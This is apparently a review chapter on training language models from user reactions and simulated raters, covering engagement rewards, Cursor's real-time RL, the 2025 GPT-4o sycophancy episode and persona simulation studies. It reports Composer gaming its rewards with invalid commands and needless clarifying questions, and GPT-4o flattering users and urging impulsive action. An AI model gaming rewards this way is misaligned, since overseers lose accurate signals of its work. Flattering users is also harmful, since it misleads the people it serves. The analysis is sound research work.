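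The safety score also fell in both trained versions, despite the separate safety reward. Users seldom give a heart to a refusal, even a justified one, so the reward model tended to score refusals low, and filtering the training data barely helped. Han and colleagues say that the method maintains helpfulness and safety, but that is hard to reconcile with a 16% drop in helpfulness. The live test measured the same reaction that the generator had learned to attract, and it didn't establish whether people got better help.

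### Follow-up messages

A follow-up such as "shorter, and drop the joke" shows both what was wrong with a reply and how to fix it, much as an edit does. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) turned such messages into comparisons. They had the generator revise its earlier reply in response to the user's message, and treated the revision as better than the original. They used a reward model to remove revisions that scored below the original, along with other poor examples, then trained the generator on the rest with direct preference optimisation. They also gave the generator a short description of each user's tastes, which a language model had compiled from the user's past conversations.

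Many requests have no useful follow-up. For each of these, the generator wrote 64 replies, and a reward model, given the user's description, picked the best and the worst as a pair.

Ten people compared replies from the trained and original generators, and preferred the generator trained on rewrites 72.6% of the time and the one trained with the 64-reply method 74.0% of the time. It is less clear how much the users' complaints contributed. On an automatic test against ChatGPT's replies, the original generator won 32.5% of comparisons and the one trained on rewrites won 52.0%. A third version, trained on rewrites made without either the complaint or the earlier reply, won 46.3%, so about 14 of the 20 points gained didn't depend on what users had complained about. Without the filtering, the gain from rewrites shrank to roughly a tenth, which suggests that much of it came from the existing reward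 model.

Another weakness of the training data was that Jin and colleagues kept the users' messages but replaced ChatGPT's replies with new ones from their own generator. A user who wrote "add some numbers" was reacting to a reply that was no longer in the data, and the new reply might already have had numbers in it. The researchers also trained on fixed data and never tested the result on live users.

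Other attempts have had mixed results. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found that using the content of users' complaints helped a model with short questions but not with longer, more complex ones. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) omits the rewrite. Suppose someone asks whether a tune is a jig, gets a paragraph, and replies "yes or no only". After seeing that message, the generator gives a one-word answer a much higher probability than it did before. Training moves the original probabilities towards these later ones. Training this way on WildChat conversations improved models' scores on standard instruction-following tests without harming their other abilities. The method relies on the generator to interpret the complaint correctly, and an unreasonable complaint could change the probabilities just as a fair one does.

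### Rewarding engagement

A developer can also reward engagement directly, without asking users for their opinion. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) did this at Chai Research, whose app lets people talk to artificial friends, mentors and fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* describes their method. They labelled a reply as engaging if the user carried on talking after it. Under a second rule, they labelled it as bad if the user asked for another version. They trained a small reward model to predict these labels. The chatbot then wrote four replies to each message, and the app sent the one that the reward model scored highest (best-of-n sampling with n = 4).

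In a test lasting thirty days, Irvine and colleagues compared three reward models with having none.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for another version | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The last column is uncertain by about 4.5 points either way, but the reward model that lengthened conversations most did least to bring people back. In other tests, with different settings and more data, conversation length rose by up to 70%.

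Irvine and colleagues also found that these measures depend on more than the words of a reply. Delaying every reply by one second made conversations 3% shorter, and a two-second delay made them 6% shorter. The problem with star ratings was that users gave the maximum of four stars to 84% of the messages they rated. A reward model trained to predict four stars had no clear effect on conversation length, while one trained to predict at least two stars lengthened conversations by about 9%, so the rare low ratings seem to have been more useful than the high ones.

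### Retraining every few hours

By 2026 Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, was retraining its coding model Composer on live use several times a day. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours. The company collects user reactions to the current version, converts them into rewards, adjusts the model, runs automatic tests and releases the result. Because the cycle is short, nearly all the reactions concern the version being trained.

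In a live comparison, Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.3% more often, and users sent 3.1% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. Replies also arrived 10.3% faster. Chai found that delay alone changes behaviour, so the faster replies may explain some of the improvement.

Composer also learned to exploit gaps in the rewards. Cursor originally discarded any example in which Composer issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to avoid a penalty by issuing one when it was likely to fail a task. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures. Composer later learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalised for code it hadn't written. Its editing rate fell steeply until staff noticed and changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to get away with in live use, because real users want their work done. That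 may be true of tricks that users notice, but both of these exploited the rules for turning behaviour into rewards, which users never see, and Cursor caught the second through its own monitoring.

Cursor trained an earlier model, which suggests code as a programmer types, on whether programmers accepted its suggestions. The retrained version made 21% fewer suggestions, and their acceptance rate was 28% higher. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, programmers probably accepted about as many suggestions as before and had fewer unwanted ones to dismiss.

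### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known failure involving user feedback is an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI began releasing it on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company had concluded that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

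The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of each user, and a new reward based on thumbs up and thumbs down. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The thumbs data probably made the shift larger, because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. OpenAI's earlier, shorter note, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

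The accounts support the view that thumbs data contributed to the episode, but they don't establish how much, though people often describe it as the only cause. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no comparison of the update with and without the new reward.

OpenAI's tests missed the problem. The update did well on automatic tests, but none of those that a new version had to pass measured sycophancy, even though the company's written principles discouraged it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and their specific worries were mostly about tone and style. In a live test, the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Faced with a choice between the testers' unease and the users' approval, OpenAI released the update.

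The live test was a poor check on this fault because it relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and so shared the weakness of the new reward. If flattery gets more thumbs up, training on those ratings will increase flattery, and the increase will look like an improvement in a test that counts them.

Afterwards OpenAI said that it would block a release over behaviour or personality problems even when live tests looked good. It also promised to test for sycophancy before each release, give hands-on testing more weight, let volunteers try some updates early and announce even subtle changes. It said it would give users' long-term satisfaction more weight in its use of feedback, but it did not explain how it would measure that satisfaction or promise to stop using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

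Later models seem to have improved. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports 56 conversations of twenty turns each, in which ChatGPT-5 was less sycophantic and reinforced delusions less than ChatGPT-4o in the ordinary chat interface. The study can't establish which of OpenAI's changes was responsible. It also found that models behaved quite differently in the chat interface and through the API, the connection that programmers and automatic tests normally use. Sycophancy has persisted in some kinds of conversation. Anthropic reported in 2026, in a passage quoted on Simon Willison's weblog, that Claude was sycophantic in 9% of conversations in which people asked it for personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

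### Whether behaviour is more honest than opinion

Han and colleagues object that hired raters follow a company's guidelines and may not share ordinary users' priorities. Behind this is a broader argument for learning from what users do:

1. People who are asked for an opinion may answer carelessly, say what they think is expected, or make up a preference on the spot.
2. People who use a system for their own purposes bear the cost when it serves them badly.
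3. People act on what they really want when mistakes cost them something.
4. So what people do with a system is better evidence of what they want than what they say about it.

Hired raters' choices give good reason to accept the first premise. For instance, they preferred summaries that merely copied the article. The second premise applies to a programmer whose code has to run, but not to hearts and thumbs, which are unsolicited opinions that take no effort or risk to give. The GPT-4o episode is therefore evidence against thumbs more than against behavioural signals in general. In the PRISM-X study, behavioural signals agreed only weakly with people's stated preferences, but the mismatch alone doesn't show which of the two is wrong.

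Habit is a problem for the third premise. Someone may open a companion app every night mainly because they opened it the night before. Each visit takes so little effort that nothing prompts them to ask whether they still enjoy it. This person would count as a success in Chai's retention figures, just like someone who looks forward to the conversation all day.

Persuasion is a more serious problem, because a generator can get good reactions by changing what its users believe or want. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, from one week in December 2025, for the potential to distort users' beliefs, replace their value judgements or take over their decisions. It found the potential for severe distortion of beliefs in 0.076% of conversations, about one in 1,300. Most often, the model validated what the user already believed, and the user built on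 that validation and came back for more. Users gave a thumbs up more often than usual to conversations with the potential for these effects.

Users may also react to a response before it causes harm. A user may thank the model for help with an angry message to a friend, send it, and lose the friend the next day. In the same study, ratings were lower than usual when there were signs that users had made a value judgement or taken an action against their own values. So people revise their opinions once they see the consequences. But the researchers could detect regret only if the user expressed it in the conversation, and someone who has lost a friend over a message has little reason to go back and tell the chatbot.

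Defenders of behavioural signals can reply that developers should wait long enough for delayed harm to appear, and measure something that reflects the consequences. This works well in some cases. Code that is still in use after a month probably does its job, and a musician who still plays a generated tune after a month probably likes it.

For a general chatbot, waiting makes the signal harder to use. If someone sends 20 messages a day for thirty days, all 600 replies share one outcome, which is whether the person was still using the chatbot at the end. This makes it hard to tell during training which replies helped. Han and colleagues warn that very long-term signals such as retention can be much harder to predict. To measure retention, Irvine and colleagues had to keep each group of users on the same chatbot for the whole thirty days.

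Waiting also doesn't correct for habit, which grows stronger with time, or for lasting persuasion. A developer could instead ask users a week later whether the advice had turned out well. This would probably be the best measure for personal advice, but it is direct feedback, so a developer who uses it is no longer claiming that users' behaviour is more honest evidence than their opinions.

### What users have agreed to

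Unlike a hired rater, a ChatGPT user may not know that they are supplying judgements through their conversations. International Business Times reports that consumer plans permit training unless the user opts out, and that contractors read real conversations, which can include personal details. Not opting out doesn't show that a user agreed, since they may never have found the setting. Someone who accepts that a computer will process their messages may still not expect a stranger to read them.

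Chai also published the anonymised conversations from its study, along with their labels. The dataset contains 50 million partial conversations, many presumably with characters that users treated as friends. Someone who has described their job, town and divorce may still be identifiable after their name is removed. *Who's in Charge?* handled similar material more cautiously, using a tool that automatically groups conversations and gives researchers summaries of the groups instead of transcripts.

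Permission to train on a conversation also doesn't obviously cover a developer's other uses of it. Jin and colleagues compiled descriptions of users' tastes from their conversation histories, and a user who shares one conversation might object to a profile drawn from all of them. Chai's users took part in an experiment in which the app chose replies to keep them talking. Conversations also mention people who never used the system, such as a user's sick partner, and those people had no setting that let them opt out.

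Asking for clearer consent would also affect the signal. Jin and colleagues expect users to comment more if they know a model learns from their comments, and some would presumably comment to steer it. Others, most likely those who care most about privacy, would opt out, and the generator would learn less about what they like.

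## How a language model can stand in for a person

A developer who wants to know what someone thinks of a new tune can pay them for an opinion or wait until they use a product. The developer can also use a language model to predict the reaction without involving the person.

A simulated rater makes these predictions for a particular person or kind of person. Unlike most reward models, it takes a description of the listener as well as the tune, so a developer can compare the predicted reactions of a retired dance teacher and a teenage drummer.

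The training data differ too. A reward model learns from ratings, votes or clicks, while much of what a simulated rater can draw on comes from reviews, arguments, diaries and interviews that weren't meant as ratings.

In practice the two overlap, because developers build most reward models for text from language models. Some uses of a language model fall in between, such as when Ma and colleagues used one to label 110,000 pairs of clips. A general-purpose model can pick the better of two clips without training on ratings, but the question doesn't specify whose taste to apply.

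### The argument from internet text

The case for simulated raters has four premises:

1. Text on the internet records how people react to things, and often why.
2. A model that predicts this text does better if it represents who is writing and what that person likes.
3. A developer can use that representation to ask about works that didn't exist when people wrote the text.
4. The answers are close enough to real people's answers to train a generator on.

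Reactions are plentiful. *HumanLM* (Wu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) assembled 216,000 responses from 26,000 people, including book reviews, comments on news videos and replies to strangers' family problems. Written responses can include the reason for a judgement, which a vote leaves out. For example, a listener might write that the second half of a tune drags.

People who post online are not typical. The 40,000 book reviews in Wu and colleagues' collection came from 209 customers, and most people who buy a book never review it. A listener who enjoys a tune and says nothing leaves no text for a model to learn from. A simulated rater may not need a balanced sample, though, because the developer chooses which kind of listener to ask about, and the model needs only some text about each kind. People who don't post also appear in what others write, such as interviews, novels and a daughter's post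 about her father's records. These accounts help, but they may reflect what the writer expects such people to say more than what they would say themselves.

A language model predicts text better if it infers something about the writer. For example, if a comment under a tune begins "I've played for dancers for forty years, and this", the next words are more likely to be about the rhythm than about how relaxing the tune is. Training rewards such inferences even though nobody has labelled the writer's occupation or tastes.

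A model can also lower its prediction error by learning a writer's phrasing, which affects far more of the words in a comment than the writer's opinion does. When Wu and colleagues trained models to imitate users' comments, the models picked up tone and emojis but often took the opposite side from the real user.

Evidence from simulated surveys suggests that models can use more than a person's phrasing to predict their answers. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues gave a language model the transcript of a long interview with someone and asked it to answer a survey as that person. When they replaced the transcript with a bullet-point summary that kept the facts but removed the speaker's way of talking, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. The model must have relied mainly on facts about the person's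 life, and to predict opinions from those facts it had to use information about which circumstances tend to go with which views.

A new tune has no reviews, so a model's verdict on it depends on what the model learned from reactions to other things. The models that developers can most easily question are chat assistants, and the training that makes them helpful also changes how they write. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) scored how closely simulated messages match those of real users on features such as vocabulary and sentence structure, with 1 meaning a match. When they told assistant versions of Google's Gemma 3 to act as users, the models scored between 0.51 and 0.59, and the two larger ones scored lower than the smallest. A model that writes like a polite assistant may give a polite verdict on behalf of someone who would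 have hated the tune.

Developers can avoid this by taking a base model, which hasn't yet been trained as an assistant, and training it on what real users wrote. When Naous and colleagues did this, the scores rose to between 0.75 and 0.86. But realistic wording doesn't guarantee realistic judgement. They trained six versions of one simulator, and the version that best matched when real users complained had the least realistic wording.

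Developers have to test whether a simulated rater's answers are close enough to a person's to train on, and the result may depend on how they build the rater.

### Asking for a verdict

The simplest simulated rater answers a multiple-choice question. The developer writes a prompt that describes the rater, presents two works labelled A and B, and asks for one letter. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word, part of a word or single character), so the developer can read the probabilities of "A" and "B" instead of having the model pick one.

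Suppose the rater is a fiddle player who plays for dancers, and the choice is between two continuations of the same opening bars. Continuation A is steady and B is heavily syncopated. The model gives "A" a probability of 0.60, "B" 0.30, and all other answers, such as "Both", a combined 0.10. Counting only A and B, A gets 0.60/0.90, or 67%.

Language models often favour an option because of its position, so the developer swaps the labels and asks again. This time the steady tune gets 0.48 and the syncopated one 0.42, so the steady tune's share is 53%. The average of the two results is 60%, which corresponds to a score gap of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4, in the Bradley–Terry formula. The developer can use that gap as a reward, or train towards 60% as Cho and colleagues did with lopsided and close votes.

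The developer needs two queries to read the probabilities. If the developer could see only the letter the model picked, telling 60% from 50% would take about a hundred answers. But the 60% is ambiguous. It could mean that this player would choose the steady tune on six days out of ten, or that six in ten such players would choose it every time. The player might also have a firm preference that the model can't identify, in which case the 60% measures only the model's uncertainty.

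The same method can score one work at a time. *Generalist Reward Models* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which the model is given a question and an answer and asked whether the answer is correct. The score is the probability the model assigns to "Yes". For a tune, the model could be asked whether this player would want to learn it.

### From a short description to a long interview

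Persona conditioning means giving a language model a description of a person and asking it to answer as that person would. The descriptions are easy to produce because a language model can write them too. *Benchmarking In-context Experiential Learning Through Repeated Product Recommendations* (Yang, Yen and colleagues, 2025) drew on a collection of a million machine-written personas to create simulated customers for real Amazon products.

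In one system, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro each read a simulated customer's persona and the product details, then score every product from 0 to 100 for how much the customer would like it. The customer's score is the average of the two. If the persona has curly hair, products that enhance curls get high scores and straighteners get low ones. When a shopping assistant recommends a product, GPT-4o writes the customer's comment. Its prompt includes the customer's three favourite products and how far the recommended one fell short of the best.

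The comment therefore explains a score that already exists. It may help a shopping assistant find a better product, but it isn't independent evidence of why the customer gave that score. Yang and colleagues also checked that the scores were stable. Repeated scoring changed them by about 4 points on average, compared with a standard deviation of about 25 within a product category. Stability doesn't show that the scores are right, and these customers have no real counterparts to check against. Yang and colleagues wanted consistent tastes that a shopping assistant could learn, and they say they weren't trying to reproduce real buyers.

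Persona conditioning also works for pictures. In *Visual Personalization Turing Test*, Abdal, Burgess and colleagues (2026) created about 10,000 synthetic personas, each with thirty written descriptions of pictures the persona might post. A model that accepts images judges whether a new picture could plausibly have come from that persona. In a small trial, they trained a network to predict this judge's scores, which made the network in effect a reward model for a simulated rater.

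Their test is based on what a person might make or share, which may differ from what that person would like. A musician who writes only slow airs may prefer listening to reels. A generator trained to pass the test would learn to imitate the musician's slow airs and might never write the reel the musician would enjoy most.

A short description also leaves out most of what makes one person's answers differ from another's. In Park and colleagues' study, simulations given only demographic details, such as age, race and political views, matched people's survey answers about as often as the most common answer to each question did. As an alternative, the researchers let people describe themselves at length.

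Researchers recruited 1,052 adults in the United States in 2024. An AI interviewer spoke to each for about two hours, using questions about their life stories and views on social issues from the American Voices Project, an existing interview study. A text-to-speech model read each question aloud, a speech recogniser transcribed the answer, and GPT-4o decided whether to ask a follow-up or move on. Participants spoke an average of 6,491 words each.

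To simulate a participant, the researchers put the whole interview transcript into a prompt, told a language model to imitate that person, and asked up to four survey questions at a time. They didn't train the model on the participant. The original study used GPT-4o and a prompt that divided the task into four steps. The researchers have since repeated the study with Claude Opus 5.5. They removed survey questions that closely resembled the interview questions, so that the model couldn't just repeat an answer from the transcript.

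Even so, the researchers estimated that the interview transcripts stated the answers to about one in ten survey questions and gave some basis for inferring the answers to another four in ten. For example, if someone mentions being a full-time student, the model can infer that they probably don't have a supervisor at work. For the remaining half, the model presumably had to rely on what it knew about similar people.

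Researchers can test these simulations because they model real participants. An earlier system, in *Generative Agents* (2023), gave invented characters a memory of what they had observed, along with reflections and plans. The researchers interviewed the characters but had no real person to ask the same questions, so they compared the answers with ones that crowdworkers wrote in character.

An interview about childhood and politics may reveal little about which jigs someone likes. Park and colleagues similarly warn that an interview about fashion would not be worth conducting for a task about exercise. A developer training a tune generator would do better to ask which tunes a musician plays, which ones they have stopped playing, and why.

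Such interviews could be fairly cheap. Participants received 60 dollars for the interview and the first round of surveys, so paying a hundred people would cost 6,000 dollars, while a million human judgements at twenty seconds each would cost about 280,000 dollars. The developer would also pay for the model to process a long transcript each time it judged a tune, though using a summary would reduce that cost.

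### Training on what real users wrote

People often respond to a tune with a remark instead of choosing between two options. A simulator can write the remark a particular person might make, and a second language model, the judge, can turn it into a score. Remarks are the kind of text that language models learned from, but scoring them adds another source of error. For example, the judge could misread whether "well, that's different" is praise.

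Wu and colleagues trained a simulator of this kind on users' real comments. They didn't simply train it to copy the text, because the same user wouldn't write the same comment twice and different phrases can express the same opinion. If a judge scores the whole comment instead, one with the right emotion and the wrong opinion can earn the same score as the reverse, so the score doesn't show which part to keep.

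HumanLM, their method, makes the simulator spell out what might lie behind a comment. It works as follows:

1. A language model writes a profile of each user from up to twenty of their earliest comments.
2. Training selects one of six aspects of the user's state of mind: belief, goal, value, stance, emotion or way of communicating.
3. The simulator reads the profile and a new post, then writes several guesses about that aspect, such as "empathy towards victims".
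4. A judge compares the guesses with the comment the user actually wrote and scores each from 0 to 1.
5. Reinforcement learning makes the higher-scoring guesses more probable.

The judge scores the guesses together because, when it scored them separately, a vague guess could get the same full marks as a precise one. The simulator also learns to write complete comments after reasoning about the user's state of mind, and the judge scores the comments too.

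HumanLM averaged 13.2 out of 100 on comments kept out of training, scored by how well it captured what the user had expressed. The model it started from averaged 9.5, and one trained only to imitate users' text averaged 6.5. All three scores are low, but their ranking supports Wu and colleagues' claim that copying people's words is a poor way to learn their views. The method's weakness is that nobody asked the users what they believed or felt. The judge inferred it from their comments, so any misreading became part of the training signal.

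A method that starts from people's words can also miss what they leave unsaid. Someone who gets a poor answer from a chatbot may just rephrase the question. Naous and colleagues therefore trained simulators to write an evaluation, hidden from the chatbot, before each message. It has five parts: a thought in the user's voice, a rating from 1 to 5, whether the chatbot followed the instructions, whether the user's reaction was critical, approving or neutral, and a few words of feedback.

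In one example, a simulated user wants help with a browser extension and gets an unhelpful reply. The simulator writes an evaluation, with a rating of 2 and the note "Misunderstood my setup", and then the user's next message, which is only "try something different". The evaluation gives much more detail about the fault than the message does. Naous and colleagues call it latent intrinsic feedback, because it is hidden and comes from the simulator. During training, the rating can serve directly as the reward, so the developer doesn't need a separate judge.

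Gemini 3.1 Pro read conversations from WildChat and wrote 238,636 evaluations on the users' behalf, and the simulators learned to produce similar ones. Gemini labelled the user's reaction as neutral in 84.6% of cases, so the ratings usually rested on little more than its view of how a user would have felt. Naous and colleagues compared the simulators' ratings with ones that people had given in a separate set of conversations and found moderate agreement.

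### Rewards from next-token probabilities

In all these methods, a model produces a judgement or reaction. Li and colleagues argue that the probabilities a language model gives to text already contain a reward, which a developer can use without further training or human ratings.

Before a language model chooses a token, it computes a number called a logit for every candidate. It then converts the logits into probabilities:

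π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a)/α) / Σ exp(Q(s, b)/α)

Here s is the text so far, a is a possible next token, Q(s, a) is its logit, and the sum covers every token b that could come next. The constant α controls how strongly the model favours tokens with high logits.

Li and colleagues connect this formula to inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from someone's behaviour to a reward that would explain it. In the version they use, Q(s, a) stands for the total reward an expert can expect after choosing token a, and the expert chooses tokens with higher totals more often. Finding the Q that best explains a collection of expert writing is the same calculation as training a language model to predict that writing. The logits of a trained model can therefore serve as Q, and the reward for a single token is

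r(s, a) = α log π(a|s) + V(s) − V(s′)

where s′ is the text after adding the token, and V(s) = α log Σ exp(Q(s, b)/α) is the total reward expected from s onwards. When the rewards for all the tokens are added up, each V except the first cancels, which leaves

r(whole output) = α log π(output | prompt) + V(prompt)

The last term is the same for every output to a given prompt, so it does not affect comparisons. Of two outputs to the same prompt, the one to which the model assigns a higher probability has the higher reward.

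This can go badly wrong for tunes. Suppose tune A repeats one note eight times, and the model gives each repeat a probability of 0.9 because the pattern is easy to predict. Tune B has eight varied notes with a probability of 0.3 each. With α at 1, A's reward is 8 × log 0.9, or −0.8, and B's is 8 × log 0.3, or −9.6. (The prompt's term is omitted because it is the same for both.) With this gap of 8.8, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that people would choose A more than 99.9% of the time. Branwen's generator collapsed into similar repetition because of errors in his reward model, while here the reward formula itself favours repetition. Each extra note also lowers the total, so short tunes have an advantage over long ones.

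The derivation doesn't rule out such results, because it depends on who wrote the training text. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) identifies two assumptions. The first is that adding a token has a fully predictable effect on the text, which is true because the token is simply appended. The second is that the training text consists of near-optimal demonstrations by experts, which is hard to accept when it includes bad writing from the internet as well as good. This second assumption is also about how often people make mistakes, which can't be determined by observing their behaviour, as Armstrong and Mindermann argued.

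Li and colleagues accept that many different rewards could explain the same text, so they claim only to recover preferences between outputs. They prove that the predicted probability of preferring one output to another is wrong by at most αHε/2, where H is the number of tokens and ε is the largest difference, for any token, between the model's log-probability and the expert's. For a tune of 200 notes with α = 1 and ε = 0.01, the limit is 1, which is the largest error a probability can have, so the proof guarantees nothing about such a tune.

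The reward changes with the prompt, so a developer has some control over whose standards it reflects. Li and colleagues tested this with prompts that other researchers had written for four fields, including business and entertainment, and each prompt did best on comparisons from its own field. A developer could put "a reel that experienced players love" before a tune. This would presumably make a single repeated note less probable, but the reward would still measure how typical the tune is of music with that description.

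*LC-ERD* (2026) uses the same derivation for reasoning problems and interprets the reward as a measure of logical consistency. This interpretation is more plausible for mathematics, where a step that commonly follows another is often valid, than for music, where a common next phrase may be a cliché.

Li and colleagues point out that scoring a work by the probability of "Yes" is a special case of their formula, with the work in the prompt and "Yes" as the whole output. Using the probability of "Yes" instead of the probability of a tune itself changes the measurement from how likely someone is to write the tune to how likely they are to approve of it.

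## How closely simulated raters match real people

Suppose a developer simulates a hundred dancers to find out whether they would like a new reel. If 60 of the real dancers and 60 of the simulated ones would like it, the simulation is accurate for the group. But they may be a different 60, in which case the simulation is a poor guide to any one dancer's verdict. Even a simulation that predicts verdicts well may behave unlike a real dancer, for example by requesting different tunes or complaining too politely.

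### Measures of agreement

A rank correlation measures how closely two orderings of the same works agree. It is 1 if they are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Kendall's tau is the number of pairs that both orderings rank the same way, minus the number they rank oppositely, divided by the total number of pairs. Four tunes make six pairs, so if a simulated listener orders five of the pairs as the real listener does and reverses the other, tau is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Spearman's rho measures much the same thing by correlating the works' positions in the two orderings.

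Top-choice accuracy is how often a simulation correctly names a person's favourite option. Random guessing among four options gives 25%, but that is a weak baseline. If 40% of people share the same favourite, always naming that option gives 40% accuracy without any information about the individual.

Self-consistency is how often people give the same judgement when asked again or in a different way. It is a useful benchmark because it is unreasonable to expect a simulation to predict an answer that the person wouldn't repeat. Like agreement between raters, though, it slightly understates the highest accuracy a simulation could reach. For example, if someone has a settled preference between two tunes and reports it correctly 90% of the time, they will give the same answer twice only 82% of the time, but a simulation that always predicted the settled preference would match 90% of their answers.

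### The PRISM-X experiment

Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, ran the same experiment on real people and on simulations of them. They started from PRISM, a dataset for which 1,500 people from 75 countries had described how they wanted AI to behave and rated replies from 21 language models in 2023. Two years later, 530 of these people, from 52 countries, came back to compare four models without knowing which was which:

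- The plain model was an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1, as released.
- The pooled model was the plain model after direct preference optimisation on all the PRISM ratings together.
- The personalised model had the same kind of training but also learned a small set of numbers for each participant.
- The prompted model had no extra training and received a written description of the participant instead.

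Each participant had conversations on four themes: anything they liked, something connected with their values, something controversial, and their emotional wellbeing. They sent an opening message to four models and picked the best reply. Then they talked to all four for at least two minutes, ranked them, rated them out of 100 and said how much they would pay for each.

| Model | Picked after one reply | Rating compared with plain | Weekly price compared with plain | Length of first reply |
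|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 31.8% | +5.8 | +$0.43 | 355 characters |
| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.3 | +$0.33 | 355 characters |
| Plain | 22.0% | – | – | 306 characters |
| Prompted | 17.7% | −3.6 | −$0.22 | 262 characters |

Training on human judgements helped, but personalising the model to each individual added only about 1.5 rating points over training on everyone's pooled judgements. Much of the benefit came from reply length. Each extra 100 characters in the first reply multiplied the odds that a participant would pick it by 1.57. After a correction for length, the personalised model still led the plain one, the pooled model's lead shrank sharply, and the prompted model was no longer clearly behind in people's choices and rankings.

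The two trained models' replies were also more flattering and more like a friend's. A language model scored all the replies from 1 to 10 on each trait, and those from the trained models were about half a point higher on both. Participants gave higher ratings to replies with either trait, even after the correction for length, although they favored specific, tailored answers more strongly.

In the simulated half of the study, GPT-4o played each participant, using a prompt with the person's demographic details, their statement of how AI should behave and their description of their own values. In one version, GPT-4o read the transcripts of the participant's four conversations and ranked the models. In the other, it received only the theme, held its own conversations with the four models and ranked them.

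### Predicting the group

Both versions of the simulated rater came close to the human result overall. Kirk and colleagues converted the rankings into a popularity score for each model, using an extension of the Bradley–Terry formula that handles whole rankings. The human and simulated scores correlated at 0.99 when GPT-4o read the real transcripts and at 0.98 when it held its own conversations. The version that read the transcripts ranked the pooled model above the personalised one, but people had ranked those two almost equally.

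These correlations rest on only four models, and their order was easy to get right. A rater that only counted characters would have ranked the two trained models first, the plain one next and the prompted one last, and GPT-4o favoured longer replies about as strongly as people did. This is good evidence that simulated raters can detect a large difference that most people respond to in the same way, but weak evidence that they can detect a subtle one.

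Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, set a harder test with data from 20 surveys and experiments. They described a group of people to a language model and asked it to predict what share would give each answer. Say 60% of listeners like a tune, 30% don't mind it and 10% dislike it. A guess of one third each puts 26.7% of the listeners in the wrong category, and a guess of 50%, 30% and 20% puts 10% of them there. The score for the better guess is 100 × (1 − 10/26.7), or about 63. A perfect prediction scores 100, and assuming that every answer is equally common scores 0. (In the actual benchmark, the 26.7 is an average over the whole dataset, because the score would otherwise be undefined when people really do split evenly.)

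The best of 45 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8. Most scored under 20, and ten scored below zero. The models did better on stated opinions than on choices, such as which gamble to take. Letting a model reason for longer made little difference.

Hu and colleagues report two findings that matter for taste. They compared 13 models before and after the training that turns a language model into an assistant. This training improved predictions by up to 40 points where people largely agreed, but made them worse where people disagreed most. The five best models scored 1.3 to 4.6 points lower when predicting a particular group instead of the whole population, although the researchers had chosen questions on which groups differ.

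Those models date from 2025 or earlier. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) includes results for Claude Opus 5.5, which saw some example answers first. On European opinion surveys, its predictions put about 6% of the answers in the wrong category. It got the direction of differences between groups right 80.9% of the time, but a statistical model that used only demographic details was right 76.8% of the time. Opinion surveys are familiar material, so these results may be weak evidence of how well the model would predict reactions to something new.

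Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2026) compared simulated and real reactions to new texts in *How Well Can LLMs Simulate Real Learner Evaluations of Educational Feedback?* They had 4,478 evaluations from 321 Japanese high-school students, who had read machine-written feedback on their biology answers and rated it on six criteria, such as clarity. The feedback came in six styles, so there were 36 average ratings, one for each combination of style and criterion. The best models ranked these averages much as the students did, with a rank correlation of about 0.7.

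Telling a model about the students' personalities had inconsistent effects. It halved Gemini 3.5 Flash's average error and raised its rank correlation from 0.43 to 0.71. With the older Gemini 2.5 Flash, the error also fell, but the rank correlation dropped from 0.53 to 0.10. Ranking matters more than average error for training, because the general level of the scores cancels out.

A simulation can also get a group's average right but its spread wrong. When Park and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 only people's demographic details, the simulated survey answers varied 70% as much as the real ones. Adding interviews and earlier survey answers raised this to 87%. With too little variation, something that half of a group loves and half hates could look like something everybody finds passable. A simulated person's answer to one question also predicted their answers to others more strongly than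 a real person's did.

### Predicting the person

GPT-4o was much less successful with individuals in PRISM-X. It named the participant's favourite model 40.1% of the time when it read the real transcripts and 32.3% of the time when it held its own conversations. To measure self-consistency, Kirk and colleagues turned each participant's ratings into a ranking and compared it with the ranking that person had given directly. The favourites matched 68.8% of the time. Kendall's tau was 0.22 and 0.11 for the two simulations, respectively, and 0.57 for people's self-consistency. This means the simulations ordered about 61% and 56% of pairs as the person did, while people's own two rankings agreed on about 79%.

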